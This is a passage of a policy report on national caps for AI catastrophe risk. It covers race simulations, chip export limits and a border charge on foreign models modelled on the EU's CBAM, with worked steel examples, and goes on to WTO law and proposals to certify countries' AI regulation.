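A national cap has more influence on foreign developers in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In its model, when disaster risk is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. A binding and visible cap could then persuade a foreign developer to stop too. If firms cannot easily see whether others have stopped, each waits for the others to give up first.

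However, the value of winning can outweigh the shared danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. If the home country paused, its rival would be sure to win the race. A rival that expects to lose everything in a catastrophe would then gain by racing only if victory made its future more than about 18% better than pausing would, since 1/0.85 is 1.18. The home country's pause would give its rival less reason to race if the rival mainly feared being dominated, but more if it wanted to dominate.

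In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A leader that slowed down might therefore make a rival less tempted to develop unsafely, because the gap would shrink. Trager and his co-authors predict the opposite for close races. The experiment involved individuals in a game, so it is weak evidence about governments.

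China's first rules on generative AI suggest that competition affects safety policy there. Abiri writes that regulators removed a blanket licensing requirement from the draft before publishing the final version in July 2023, and he connects the change to Beijing's wish to support its AI industry. If China loosened those rules for fear of falling behind, less American competition might make stricter ones easier to adopt, but China might also see a chance to take the lead.

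### How a cap can backfire when a rival keeps racing

Gan simulated several kinds of restraint by a leading country while a follower six months behind raced at full speed. The simulation runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from one to the other, and its own development has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The follower builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. These values are illustrative, and the risks are far higher than those in the permit examples.

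In the table, each leakage rate is the rise in catastrophes that start abroad divided by the fall in those that start at home, calculated from Gan's rounded percentages.

| Restraint by the leading country | First catastrophe starts at home | First catastrophe starts outside | Total | Leakage rate | Total if the follower's risk continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 80% | – | 99% |
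| 12-month pause, with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | −6% | 94% |
| More safety research at the same speed | 41% | 16% | 57% | 12% | 99% |
| Capability research limited to 5% of computing, with more safety research | 11% | 31% | 41% | 32% | 86% |
| Researchers may use only older models | 51% | 36% | 87% | about 140% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 49% | 47% | 97% | about 190% | 99% |

Of the policies, the monthly ceiling most resembles a risk cap, and it has the worst result. It lowers the leader's own catastrophe probability from 75% to 65% when Gan ignores the follower, but raises the total probability from 80% to 97% when he includes the follower. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most powerful. The follower can then nearly catch up at a dangerous stage, and both countries spend longer at that stage.

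The 12-month pause works much better because the leader continues its safety research while its models are still relatively weak. The follower slows down as it runs out of methods to copy. The pause cannot safely last longer than 12 months because the follower would then overtake the leader.

Part of the measured leakage comes from how Gan counts catastrophes. When the leader only does more safety research, nothing changes abroad, yet the outside share rises from 13% to 16% because fewer catastrophes start at home first, which leaves more time for one to start abroad. This effect is too small to explain the results for the ceiling.

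A more serious limitation is Gan's assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. Under this assumption, delaying the leader also delays the end of the danger. The last column drops the assumption, and there the monthly ceiling makes almost no difference to the total. The main danger is then the follower's low level of safety. For example, when Gan limits the leader to 7.7% of its computing for capability research, the total is 90%, but it falls to 35% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress in addition to making its own.

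The simulation suggests that a government should not set the same tight limit for every month. If developers could save permits, or if the cap covered total risk over several years, they could pause early for safety research and use more of their permits later. That would be closer to the pause in the table, though Gan did not simulate a permit market.

In his model, a leader can stay ahead by using just under 1% of its computing for capability research, because at equal capability the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. But if the leader does only that minimum and no extra safety research, the total risk is still 72%, because the race takes much longer and most of the danger comes from the follower. Keeping the lead is therefore a poor measure of whether a cap has worked.

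### The claim that rules hand over the lead

AI companies have told the US government that restrictive rules would help China. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 submission, in which the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In its submission, Google described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. By September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh note, he was calling for the industry to slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up.

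Abiri replies that the case against regulation depends on three false assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules cause serious delay, and that being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

On the first point, he cites Stanford's AI Index. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the best Chinese models cut the American lead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. On MATH, a mathematics test, the lead fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. More recent estimates still put China about half a year behind. Tests also stop showing differences between the best models once they all score near the top.

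In Gan's model, diffusion fades as the gap closes, so a rival that is catching up rapidly may not overtake a slower leader. Abiri's figures therefore do not establish how long a capped country could keep its lead.

Abiri discusses delay using China's own reviews. Baidu waited about six months for ERNIE Bot's review, although most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks. He also cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration and labour policies. Neither example involves a cap that can stop a training run.

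Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, makes a stronger case against acting alone. He accepts that a country can regulate how people use AI within its borders, but argues that none can control what the world develops, because the methods are public, chips are for sale and model weights are easy to copy. He also expects governments to break agreements that become burdensome, since AI brings military power. Voters, he expects, will oppose restraint that delays medical and economic benefits. He calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

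Koonin's argument is more convincing for ordinary models than for the frontier. He says that training a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on rented chips looks the same from outside as weather forecasting. But cloud providers could probably recognise large training runs, as Heim and colleagues argued, and the largest runs need so many chips that few developers can carry them out. Koonin's point that a national cap cannot stop foreign development also concerns incomplete coverage, not leakage. His preference for American leadership assumes that foreign developers would be more dangerous. That may be true, but it would raise r and would not determine d.

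In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for similar reasons. It still promises to delay, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and few companies with a lead of months could meet that condition. In Gan's model, a rival that depends on copying might need twice as long to catch up, so judging a country by its lead alone may be too strict.

### Limiting chip sales abroad

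A government can try to stop displacement by restricting the supply of chips. In climate policy, a tax on extracting fuel, unlike one on burning it, raises the world price and leads other countries to burn less. Export limits on chips are the closest AI equivalent. In the earlier example, they would stop foreign developers from buying the extra 20,000 chips that became available when home developers ordered fewer.

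Gan estimates how much a leader with a six-month lead could gain from such limits. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Halving the rate at which methods spread lengthens it to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the total probability of catastrophe falls from 29% to 24% with either chip measure and to 18% with slower diffusion. Gan does not estimate what any of these measures would cost, so the comparison does not show which policy is better.

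The ranking also depends on how much the follower copies. Cutting the follower's own research by 10% adds about 10% of the lead to its catch-up time. Cutting diffusion by 10% adds about 10% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. If the lead is six months and catch-up takes twelve, each cut adds about 0.6 months. If catch-up takes only seven, the diffusion cut adds about 0.1 months, while the research cut still adds about 0.6. Chip limits are therefore most useful against rivals that do most of their own research.

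Foreign chipmakers can weaken export limits, just as foreign oil producers can pump more when one country taxes extraction. Abiri says Chinese companies responded to American controls by stockpiling chips, renting computing abroad and investing in domestic alternatives. He also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But patents at chip companies do not measure how much computing power Chinese AI developers have. Chinese developers' delays after the American rule on remote access suggest that shortages still slow them.

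Export limits are a remedy only for a country with power over the chip supply, and they are costly to that country. Abiri reports that American restrictions were expected to reduce Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in one quarter of 2025. A national cap that reduced domestic orders would give chipmakers another reason to press for sales abroad, and the US government has already loosened its rules on some sales to China.

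Changes in how developers improve their models could also make the remedy less effective. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that American chip controls are based on the assumption that progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. In early 2025, he saw signs that companies were getting more from models that reason longer before answering. He expects more companies to reach the frontier if pretraining matters less, and suggests that regulators also monitor the computing used to run models. Foreign developers would still need chips for that work, but a limit meant to prevent one enormous training run might no longer keep them from the frontier.

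## Charging foreign models at the border

Export limits reduce the number of chips that foreign developers can buy. A border charge would instead make foreign developers that sell in the capped country pay for their risk, as home developers do. The largest working example is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which began to apply charges in January 2026. A regulator of AI risk could copy much of its method, but the right charge would be harder to set for AI models than for steel.

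### How the EU calculates the charge

CBAM covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers pay by buying certificates, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Those importing less than 50 tonnes a year of steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers combined pay nothing for them. Mondaq reports that this exemption should free about 90% of importers from the rules while keeping at least 99% of the emissions covered.

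The calculation starts with embedded emissions, the greenhouse gases released in making the goods and their materials. An importer needs a report from an accredited verifier to use the actual figure. The verifier must visit the plant in the first year and at least once every two years after that, according to the National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026).

Importers may instead use a default value, which is the average emissions for that product in the exporting country plus a mark-up. The mark-up allows for plants that emit more than their country's average. For steel it is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. If the Commission lacks reliable data for a country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions.

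The importer then subtracts an amount for free allocation, because under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) the charge must never favour EU goods over imports. The number of certificates due per tonne of product is

E − (f × c × B), where

- E is the embedded emissions per tonne of product;
- B is the benchmark, which reflects the cleanest 10% of EU plants;
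- f is the share of free allocation that the EU has not yet phased out;
- c is the reduction the EU makes when claims for free allowances exceed the supply.

According to the WTO Center's *How will free allocation be accounted for*, a Vietnamese guide for exporters, f is 97.5% in 2026, 51.5% in 2030 and zero in 2034. The EU is making no reduction in 2026, so c is 100%.

Importers can also deduct any carbon price that the producer paid abroad, minus rebates, if an independent person certifies it. From 2027 the Commission will set default carbon prices for importers that use default emissions.

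The price of a CBAM certificate follows the average auction price of EU allowances, which the Commission calculates quarterly for 2026 and weekly from 2027. The steel news service SteelOrbis reported a price of €82.32 for the third quarter of 2026 in *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026*.

### One shipment of steel

Suppose an Italian company imported 10,000 tonnes of hot-rolled coil from an Indian blast-furnace mill in August 2026 and used the default value. *What default values apply to Indian steel exports under CBAM?*, a guide by the consultancy GreenSutra, gives the default as 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, which the mark-up raises to 4.71. The importer subtracts 1.34, which is 97.5% of the 1.37 benchmark for blast-furnace coil, and owes 3.37 certificates per tonne of steel. At €82.32 each, the certificates cost about €278 per tonne of steel, or €2.8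 million for the shipment.

EUROMETAL, a steel distributors' association, carried a report that an Italian buyer agreed in December 2025 to pay about €430 a tonne for Indian coil. Default values would have added a charge of about €270 a tonne.

The importer would pay much less if the figure were accurate. Indian blast furnaces emit 2.2 to 2.6 tonnes per tonne of crude steel, according to the energy and commodities news service Argus Media. If a verifier confirmed 2.4 tonnes for the mill and the benchmark stayed the same, the charge would be €88 a tonne. If the mill had also paid €10 for every tonne it emitted and received no rebate, the importer could deduct about €24 more.

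The charge rises as the EU withdraws free allocation. In the table, the certificate price, the benchmark and the mill's emissions stay at their 2026 levels.

| Year of import | Charge with the default value (per tonne of steel) | Charge with verified emissions of 2.4 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | €278 | €88 |
| 2030 | €400 | €139 |
| 2034 | €458 | €198 |

Free allocation still lowers the charge substantially. In the Commission's example, reported in EUROMETAL's *EC publishes sector-specific CBAM guidance for iron and steel*, a company imports 10,000 tonnes of rails in 2027 with embedded emissions of 15,670 tonnes but has to surrender only 3,690 certificates.

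CBAM charges have accrued on imports since 1 January 2026, but no importer has paid yet because the Commission will not sell certificates until 1 February 2027. Importers must declare their 2026 imports and surrender the certificates for them by 30 September 2027. Mondaq reports that those that fall short owe €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne not covered by a certificate. From 2027, importers must also hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least half of the emissions from that year's imports, after the free-allocation adjustment. It is therefore too early to measure how CBAM has affected leakage.

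### The December 2026 deal

Because CBAM mostly covers raw materials, a foreign company can avoid it by turning steel into a simple product before export. On 1 December 2026 the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to extend CBAM to 417 of these downstream products from January 2028.

SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* lists the Commission's criteria for choosing the added goods. Carbon costs must make up at least 5% of the product's total cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and production must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions. The goods are on average almost 80% steel and aluminium. The extension should raise the annual value of the imports that CBAM covers from €111 billion to €265 billion.

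The Commission proposed a list of about 180 products in December 2025, and a Parliament committee asked for 457 in July 2026, according to Infobae's *La UE acuerda extender su arancel de carbono en frontera* (2026). Parliament also opposed letting the Commission suspend the charge when prices rise, and wanted to use the revenue to help affected industries instead. The deal allows temporary exemptions for sustained price rises and for serious, unforeseen harm to the EU market.

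From July 2028, foreign companies that sell covered goods online to EU customers, not the customers, will owe certificates whatever the value of the order. This stops sellers from splitting a large delivery into small parcels to avoid the charge. Parliament and the member states still have to adopt the deal formally.

### Resource shuffling

An exporter can also lower its charge without cutting emissions, through what is called resource shuffling. Suppose a steel company has two mills that each make a million tonnes a year. One emits 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and the other 2.5. Before CBAM, the company sent half of each mill's output to the EU. Now it sends the EU everything from the cleaner mill and sells the rest elsewhere. The emissions embedded in EU imports fall by half a million tonnes, but the mills emit as much as before.

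India has the plants to do this. Its steelmakers emit 1.4 to 1.6 tonnes per tonne of steel when they use natural gas to make iron and melt it in an electric furnace, well below what blast furnaces emit. *The EU CBAM's real impact on India* (2026), by the climate think tank Sandbag, models how exporters might respond. Argus Media reports its finding that exporters of hot-rolled steel would lose €97 a tonne if the EU charged them on India's average emissions, but only about €5 if they shipped from cleaner plants.

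Sandbag also expects EU steel prices to rise as free allocation ends, which would let exporters recover part of the charge. *Will India's steel exports be impacted due to CBAM?* (Sharma, 2026) reports that rising prices would cut India's total cost from a projected €762 million to about €79 million. This would help Indian exporters but would not lower emissions.

Shuffling will become more profitable as the EU withdraws free allocation. The EU sets a lower benchmark for steel made with natural gas than for blast-furnace steel, so in 2026 a gas-based mill that emits 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel would owe only about €3 a tonne less than a blast furnace that emits 2.4. By 2034, with no free allocation and the same certificate price, the difference would be about €74 a tonne.

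The December deal gives the Commission more power to act against harmful resource shuffling. A June draft, described in SteelOrbis' *EU strengthens CBAM with broader product coverage and stricter compliance rules*, would let the Commission identify products and countries with a high risk of abuse, ask importers for more evidence and restrict the use of actual emissions data. But forcing a company to use the national average would also penalise exporters that had become cleaner, so the regulator has to distinguish a new clean mill from an old clean mill that has only changed its customers.

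### How much border measures could achieve

Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements*, simulated several border measures in a trade model with 57 countries and 131 manufacturing sectors. They raised the EU carbon price from $15 a tonne, its average in 2018, to $105, roughly its level in 2023, and calculated the fall in global emissions.

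| Border measure | Fall in global emissions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85% |
| CBAM as the EU designed it | 0.87% |
| Import tariffs that need no data on foreign emissions | 0.97% |
| The same tariffs plus export subsidies | 1.28% |
| Ideal CBAM covering every sector, with truthful reporting | 1.43% |

CBAM as designed had almost no additional effect, mainly because it covered few sectors. In reviews of other models, border adjustments lower the leakage rate by 6 to 8 percentage points, but many of those models assume broader coverage. The 417 extra products should improve on the 0.87%, though they still leave out most manufactured goods.

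Campolmi and colleagues propose the tariffs in the middle of the table as an alternative to CBAM. The EU would estimate how much a higher carbon price increases imports of each product, then set a tariff that cancels the increase. It would need to know how the carbon price affects EU producers' costs and how readily customers switch to imports, but it wouldn't need data on foreign factories. The tariffs would average 1.3%. Each tariff would be the same for every plant and country of origin, so exporters would gain little from shuffling or from sending goods through a third country.

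The export subsidies account for most of the improvement. EU producers also lose customers in other countries to dirtier rivals, and a charge on imports into the EU doesn't prevent that. A subsidy averaging 3.6% would win those customers back. An ideal CBAM does even better without subsidies, probably because it charges for all the carbon in imports, while the tariffs only undo the increase caused by the EU's own policy.

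Campolmi and colleagues' model holds the number of firms fixed, so it leaves out companies that build new plants abroad. It also omits leakage through cheaper fuel. Their results are therefore more useful for comparing border measures than for predicting total leakage.

### A border charge for AI risk

For an AI model, the equivalent charge would be

charge = home permit price × the model's assessed risk − permit costs paid elsewhere.

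Suppose the permit price at home is $200 million per basis point and an assessor finds that a foreign model adds 5 basis points of risk a year. Its developer owes $1 billion before deductions. If the developer's own government already charges it $50 million per basis point, it deducts $250 million and owes $750 million.

The charge would have to cover every form of model access, including hosted services, downloaded weights and products that contain a model. Otherwise a foreign developer could avoid it by selling a coding tool or an office assistant instead of direct access, just as a manufacturer can currently avoid CBAM by selling machinery instead of steel. A home government could adapt the EU's three tests for downstream goods and charge a product only if a covered model accounts for a large part of its cost, foreign suppliers have a significant share of the market, and the underlying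 model carries more than a minimum amount of risk.

CBAM charges the importer, but customers of hosted models often buy directly from a developer abroad. The EU's new rule for online sales would suit AI better because it makes the foreign seller responsible.

Open weights have no seller, so the government could not collect a charge based on sales. It could charge the cloud companies that host an open model or the businesses that build products on it, but those companies did not create the training risk and cannot reduce it. The charge would mostly persuade them to use another model, and the weights would remain available to everyone else. Since many Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, an American border charge would miss much of the Chinese development that worries supporters of a cap.

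Foreign developers would need either permits from the home pool or separate certificates. The EU's carbon border scheme uses certificates, which importers buy without using up allowances under the EU cap. With certificates, a home country with a cap of 60 basis points of risk could have 60 from home developers plus 5 from the foreign models it admits. If foreign developers had to buy ordinary permits instead, the combined total would stay within 60, so home developers would have to cut another 5 basis points and the permit price would rise.

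### How much of a model's risk to charge for

The carbon charge on imported steel is fairly easy to work out. If a mill sends 20% of its output to the EU, about 20% of its emissions come from making that steel. Most of the risk from a frontier model can't be divided by sales in this way, because a training run is equally dangerous whether or not customers in the importing country use the model.

Suppose the developer in the example earns 20% of its revenue in the home country. A charge in proportion to revenue would be $200 million, and a charge for the model's full risk would be $1 billion.

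The proportional charge underprices the risk. The foreign developer saves $40 million for each basis point of risk it removes, while a home developer saves $200 million in permits. If the foreign developer could remove 3 basis points through safety work that cost $300 million a year, it would save only $120 million, so it would not do the work.

The full charge might drive the developer out of the market. Suppose its worldwide revenue is $10 billion and it earns 40 cents of profit on each dollar. Its profit from the home market is then $800 million, less than the charge. If the developer cannot pass enough of the charge on to its customers or cheaply reduce its risk, it will leave. Its 5 basis points of risk will remain, and the home government will collect nothing.

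The outcome depends largely on the home market's share of the developer's revenue. The table shows the same hypothetical developer, on the assumption that it cannot reduce its risk.

| Share of revenue earned at home | Profit from home customers | Proportional charge | Full charge | Response to the full charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $80m | $20m | $1,000m | Leaves |
| 20% | $800m | $200m | $1,000m | Leaves |
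| 50% | $2,000m | $500m | $1,000m | Stays |

If the developer in the middle row could do the safety work described above, then under the full charge it would spend $300 million on that work and pay $400 million for the remaining 2 basis points. That would leave it $100 million better off than if it gave up the home market, and global risk would fall by 3 basis points. Whether the charge works well or achieves little therefore depends on how much safety work costs the developer, which the home government may not know.

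A departure would have some benefits, because home customers would move back to developers under the cap and the foreign developer would have less money for its next model. But leaving the small country in the first row would barely reduce the developer's revenue.

The EU's adjustment for free allocation offers a partial solution. Suppose the home government gives each home developer free permits for 3 basis points and deducts the same amount from what a foreign developer owes. In the example, the foreign developer pays for 2 basis points instead of 5, or $400 million. That is less than its profit from home customers, so it stays in the home market. Each basis point it removes still saves the full $200 million until its risk falls to 3 basis points. Removing 2 basis points would save $400 million and cost at most $300 million, so the developer would remove them.

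This solution would cost the home government $600 million in auction revenue for each home developer. The free amount would have to be set per developer, since a per-model amount would reward companies for releasing more models. The solution offers nothing to a developer already below 3 basis points, just as an EU importer whose emissions fall below the free allocation owes nothing but receives no refund.

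The two charges also give outside governments different incentives to introduce their own permits. If another country introduced permits at $200 million per basis point, its developer would pay $1 billion there, and the home charge would fall to zero. Under a full charge, a developer that stayed in the home market would pay $1 billion either way, so its government could collect the money itself at no extra cost to the company. Under a proportional charge, the developer's bill would rise from $200 million to $1 billion, so a government that wanted to protect its developer would not introduce permits.

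If several countries imposed the full charge, each would also have to deduct what the developer had paid the others. Without that rule, two countries would together charge the developer $2 billion for the same 5 basis points.

### Safe models for export

Developers could shuffle models as steelmakers shuffle steel. Suppose a foreign company has one model that carries 1 basis point of risk and another that carries 4. It sells only the safer model in the capped country and keeps the other for its own research or for customers elsewhere. If that country charges only for the model sold there, the company pays $200 million, and the two models still carry 5 basis points of risk in total.

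A regulator could prevent this by assessing the developer's whole operation, including models it never releases. Domestic developers would already face the same test, because a cap covers their training runs whether or not they sell the results. The charge would also need to take ownership into account, as American chip controls do, or the company could avoid it by moving its riskier project to a separate subsidiary.

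Assessing unreleased models is far harder than inspecting a steel mill, where a verifier can measure the fuel that enters a furnace, because the assessor depends on the company to reveal that the models exist. A foreign company's government may also see frontier models as a strategic asset and refuse to let foreign assessors examine them.

### Developers that refuse assessment

The home government would need default values for developers that refused assessment. CBAM's defaults encourage producers to have their emissions verified, because verified data usually reduces the importer's charge significantly. IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute, calculates that importers would pay a charge of €87 to €150 a tonne on one type of Vietnamese flat steel under the default, equivalent to a tariff of 12% to 22%.

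Producers dirtier than the default have no reason to accept verification. Suppose three AI developers carry 3, 6 and 20 basis points of risk, and the default is 8. The first two would accept assessment to lower their bills. The third, the most dangerous, would refuse and pay $1.6 billion at the default instead of $4 billion for its actual risk.

The home government could avoid this by setting the default above any plausible risk. At 30 basis points, every developer in the example would prefer assessment. A developer that still refused would owe $6 billion, which would amount to a ban for most companies. That may be the right response to a company that hides its risk, but the charge would no longer raise revenue or reward safety work. Customers would also lose a model that might be fairly safe.

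The default would be better based on the highest risk that assessors have found in a model of similar capability, wherever its developer is, than on a national average. A country may have hundreds of steel plants but only a handful of frontier developers, so one reckless company would raise the average, and with it the charge for careful developers there. Campolmi and colleagues note that defaults based on national averages also weaken producers' incentive to cut emissions and encourage them to send goods through countries with lower values. A developer could similarly sell through a partner in a country with a low default.

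The EU has struggled to publish correct default values even for emissions, which engineers can measure. Its tables run to 2,400 pages, and in July 2026 the Commission had to correct them retroactively. According to Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026), transcription mistakes had put wrong figures in the entries for Taiwan and left out values for countries including Albania and Zambia. A table of AI developers would be much shorter, but every figure in it would be open to dispute. Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by up to about a factor of ten, so a developer charged $1 billion could plausibly argue that it owed $100 million.

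A government that distrusted all such estimates could adapt Campolmi and colleagues' tariffs. If permits raised the prices of home models by 4%, a charge of about 4% on foreign models would leave customers with roughly the same choice between the two as before. The government would need domestic data on prices and customer behaviour, but would not have to assess foreign models.

This charge would limit how many home customers switch to foreign models, but it would be the same for careful and reckless foreign developers. It also would not stop customers in other countries from switching away from home developers. In the carbon simulation, export subsidies accounted for most of the effect, and an AI equivalent would pay home developers to sell more access to their models abroad. A government worried about catastrophe would have to be sure that the extra use was safer than the foreign use it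 replaced.

### Trade law

Governments would probably challenge a border charge on AI models, as they have challenged CBAM. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow a country to charge imports the equivalent of an internal tax on similar domestic goods. It may not treat imports worse than its own goods, or one member's goods worse than another's, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include measures to protect human life and health and to conserve exhaustible natural resources.

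CBAM tests these rules because it can charge two identical coils of steel differently if one mill emitted more than the other. Sharma reports that India calls CBAM discriminatory and protectionist and says it violates WTO principles and the 2015 Paris Agreement. In May 2025, Russia requested consultations with the EU, the first stage of a WTO dispute. The case may never reach a final ruling, because the losing side can stall a decision by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments.

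Free allocation makes the EU's position harder to defend, because an importer could complain of paying for carbon that EU steelmakers emit for free. The adjustment in the CBAM formula addresses this complaint, and a home government that gave its AI developers free permits would need a similar adjustment for foreign developers. Campolmi and colleagues argue that their uniform tariffs would avoid discrimination between countries. But WTO rules generally prohibit export subsidies for manufactured goods, which is a serious obstacle to the version that cut emissions by 1.28%.

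Access to a hosted AI model is probably a service, so different WTO rules would apply. Under the WTO's services agreement, a country must generally treat suppliers from all member countries alike, but it has to treat foreign suppliers as well as its own only in sectors where it has promised to. A charge on foreign models might be easier to defend than CBAM in some countries and harder in others, depending on what each promised. The agreement also has an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A government that relied on this exception would have to show that its charge reflected real differences in risk, which would be difficult with estimates this rough.

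WTO members also agreed in 1998 not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed the ban repeatedly. In 2024 they extended it only until their next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Any extension beyond that required a new decision. Some trade agreements contain their own bans. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for example, prohibits customs duties on digital products delivered electronically.

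These bans restrict customs duties but leave room for internal taxes, as the North American agreement explicitly states. A home government would therefore do better to require permits from every developer that serves home customers, wherever it is based, than to create an import duty on foreign models. The full charge fits this approach better than the proportional one, because a home developer pays for all its risk even if most of its customers are abroad. Other governments might still object that the home country was charging for activity on their territory.

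Retaliation could matter more than any legal ruling. In 2019 France introduced a tax on the revenue of large digital companies, many of them American. The United States concluded that the tax was discriminatory and in 2020 announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, though it then suspended them. The one foreign developer in the example would owe $200 million a year under the proportional charge and $1 billion under the full charge. If Britain or the EU adopted a cap and charged American developers for their models, they should expect a similar response.

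## Restricting access to foreign models

A border charge lets any foreign developer sell in the capped country if it pays. A government can instead allow a foreign model to reach domestic customers only if its developer, or the country it comes from, meets the cap's rules. Under a charge, the government sets a price and the developer decides how much risk to remove, whereas under this condition the government decides how much risk is acceptable and the developer decides whether selling there is worth meeting the rules.

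The difference can determine whether a developer that earns little at home stays. Under the full charge, the hypothetical developer in the border-charge example would spend $300 million on removing 3 of its 5 basis points of risk and pay $400 million for the other 2. It would stay only if it earned more than 17.5% of its revenue at home. If the government instead admitted any developer with 2 basis points of risk or less without a charge, the developer would spend only the $300 million, and it would stay if it earned more than 7.5% of its revenue at home.

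That works only if the government correctly guesses what developers can achieve. If it set the limit at 1 basis point and the developer could not reach it, the developer would leave and its risk would stay at 5 basis points. The lower cost is also unfair to home developers. A home developer with 2 basis points of risk has to buy $400 million of permits, so an admitted foreign rival could undercut it. The government could make foreign developers buy permits for their remaining risk too, but the condition would then include the full charge.

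### Judging the developer or the country

If the condition for access applies to developers, assessors examine each company's training runs and safeguards wherever it is based. A careful company in a country with no rules can qualify, so every company has its own reason to improve. But the assessors need the company's cooperation and probably its government's consent.

If the condition applies to countries, the home government checks whether the foreign government has a comparable cap and enforces it. It doesn't have to inspect foreign laboratories, and a national cap also covers models that developers never release. Foreign developers that want to sell in the home market have a reason to lobby their own governments for a cap. The drawback is that a careful developer in a country without a cap loses access however safe its models are, and a reckless developer in an approved country gains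 access if its own regulator fails to notice the recklessness.

In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) summarise an expert workshop on a bill that the British government was then preparing. They suggest that British law should rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency.

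### A plan to certify countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed plan for judging countries. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum safety standards and certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Before certifying a country, the IAIO would check that it had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Member countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

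One version of the standards would require licences for models, developers and data centres. Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, and would have to describe their training plan, data and hardware to the regulator beforehand. They would also need a licence to operate, which would depend on their security and record. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust the 10²⁴ threshold as algorithms became more efficient. The EU later set a threshold ten times higher for its strictest rules on general-purpose models.

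In the strongest version of the plan, the IAIO would certify a country only if its own law barred AI from uncertified countries. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, which each member would rather leave to the others. Here the punishment would be automatic, and a member that wanted to spare an offender would have to get the international rules changed. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to start. It could also unravel if one large market left, because others might then drop the requirement.

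National regulators would inspect their own companies to keep trade secrets from reaching rival states through an international inspectorate. Countries without the expertise could ask the IAIO to do the monitoring for them. Some secrets would still be a problem, because a government may refuse to explain why a standard is needed if the explanation would reveal how its best models work.

The certificate that Trager and colleagues propose covers minimum standards, which don't limit a country's total risk. For a risk cap, the IAIO would also need to certify that the country had a cap and that its assessors counted basis points of risk in roughly the same way as other countries' assessors.

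### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues model their proposal on international bodies that assess countries and leave the penalties to governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately checks countries against ICAO standards and can ban airlines from countries that fail from operating in the United States. China and the EU have related policies, so a country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

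The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does much the same for shipping. It has no power to punish, but if a country falls out of compliance, ports elsewhere can detain its ships or turn them away. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses countries' laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, and puts countries with weak ones on a "grey" or "black" list. It also assesses whether the laws work in practice, using 11 defined outcomes.

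The records of FATF and ICAO look good, but they don't show how much either body reduced harm. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They also note that money laundering is hard to measure, so better compliance may not mean less of it. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, when airlines carried thousands of times more passengers. But airlines would have become safer anyway, because crashes destroy expensive aircraft and frighten customers, and aircraft improved enormously.

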